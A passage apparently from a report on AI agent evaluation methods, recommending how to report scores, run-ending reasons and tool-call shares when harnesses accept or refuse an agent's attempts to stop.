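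Gain per unit of working time overstates the performance of models that stop early. Reporting it both for the whole run and for a window in which nearly all runs are still working would reduce the problem. Reports of why runs ended should at least distinguish deliberate submissions from crashes, time or context limits, and replies that merely lacked a tool call. For safety tests, METR also asks for a written explanation of each failed run, so that an outside reviewer can check it against the transcript.

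If the harness refuses stops, every model will use close to 100% of its budget, so the share used is almost uninformative. The score at each agent's first attempt to stop would again be more useful. Evaluators could also report the share of replies that contained a tool call, as AISI did, which would reveal whether a model spent half the run sending sign-off messages instead of working. If they can afford it, they could run the same prompts in a harness that accepts stops and in one that refuses them, and publish both scores.
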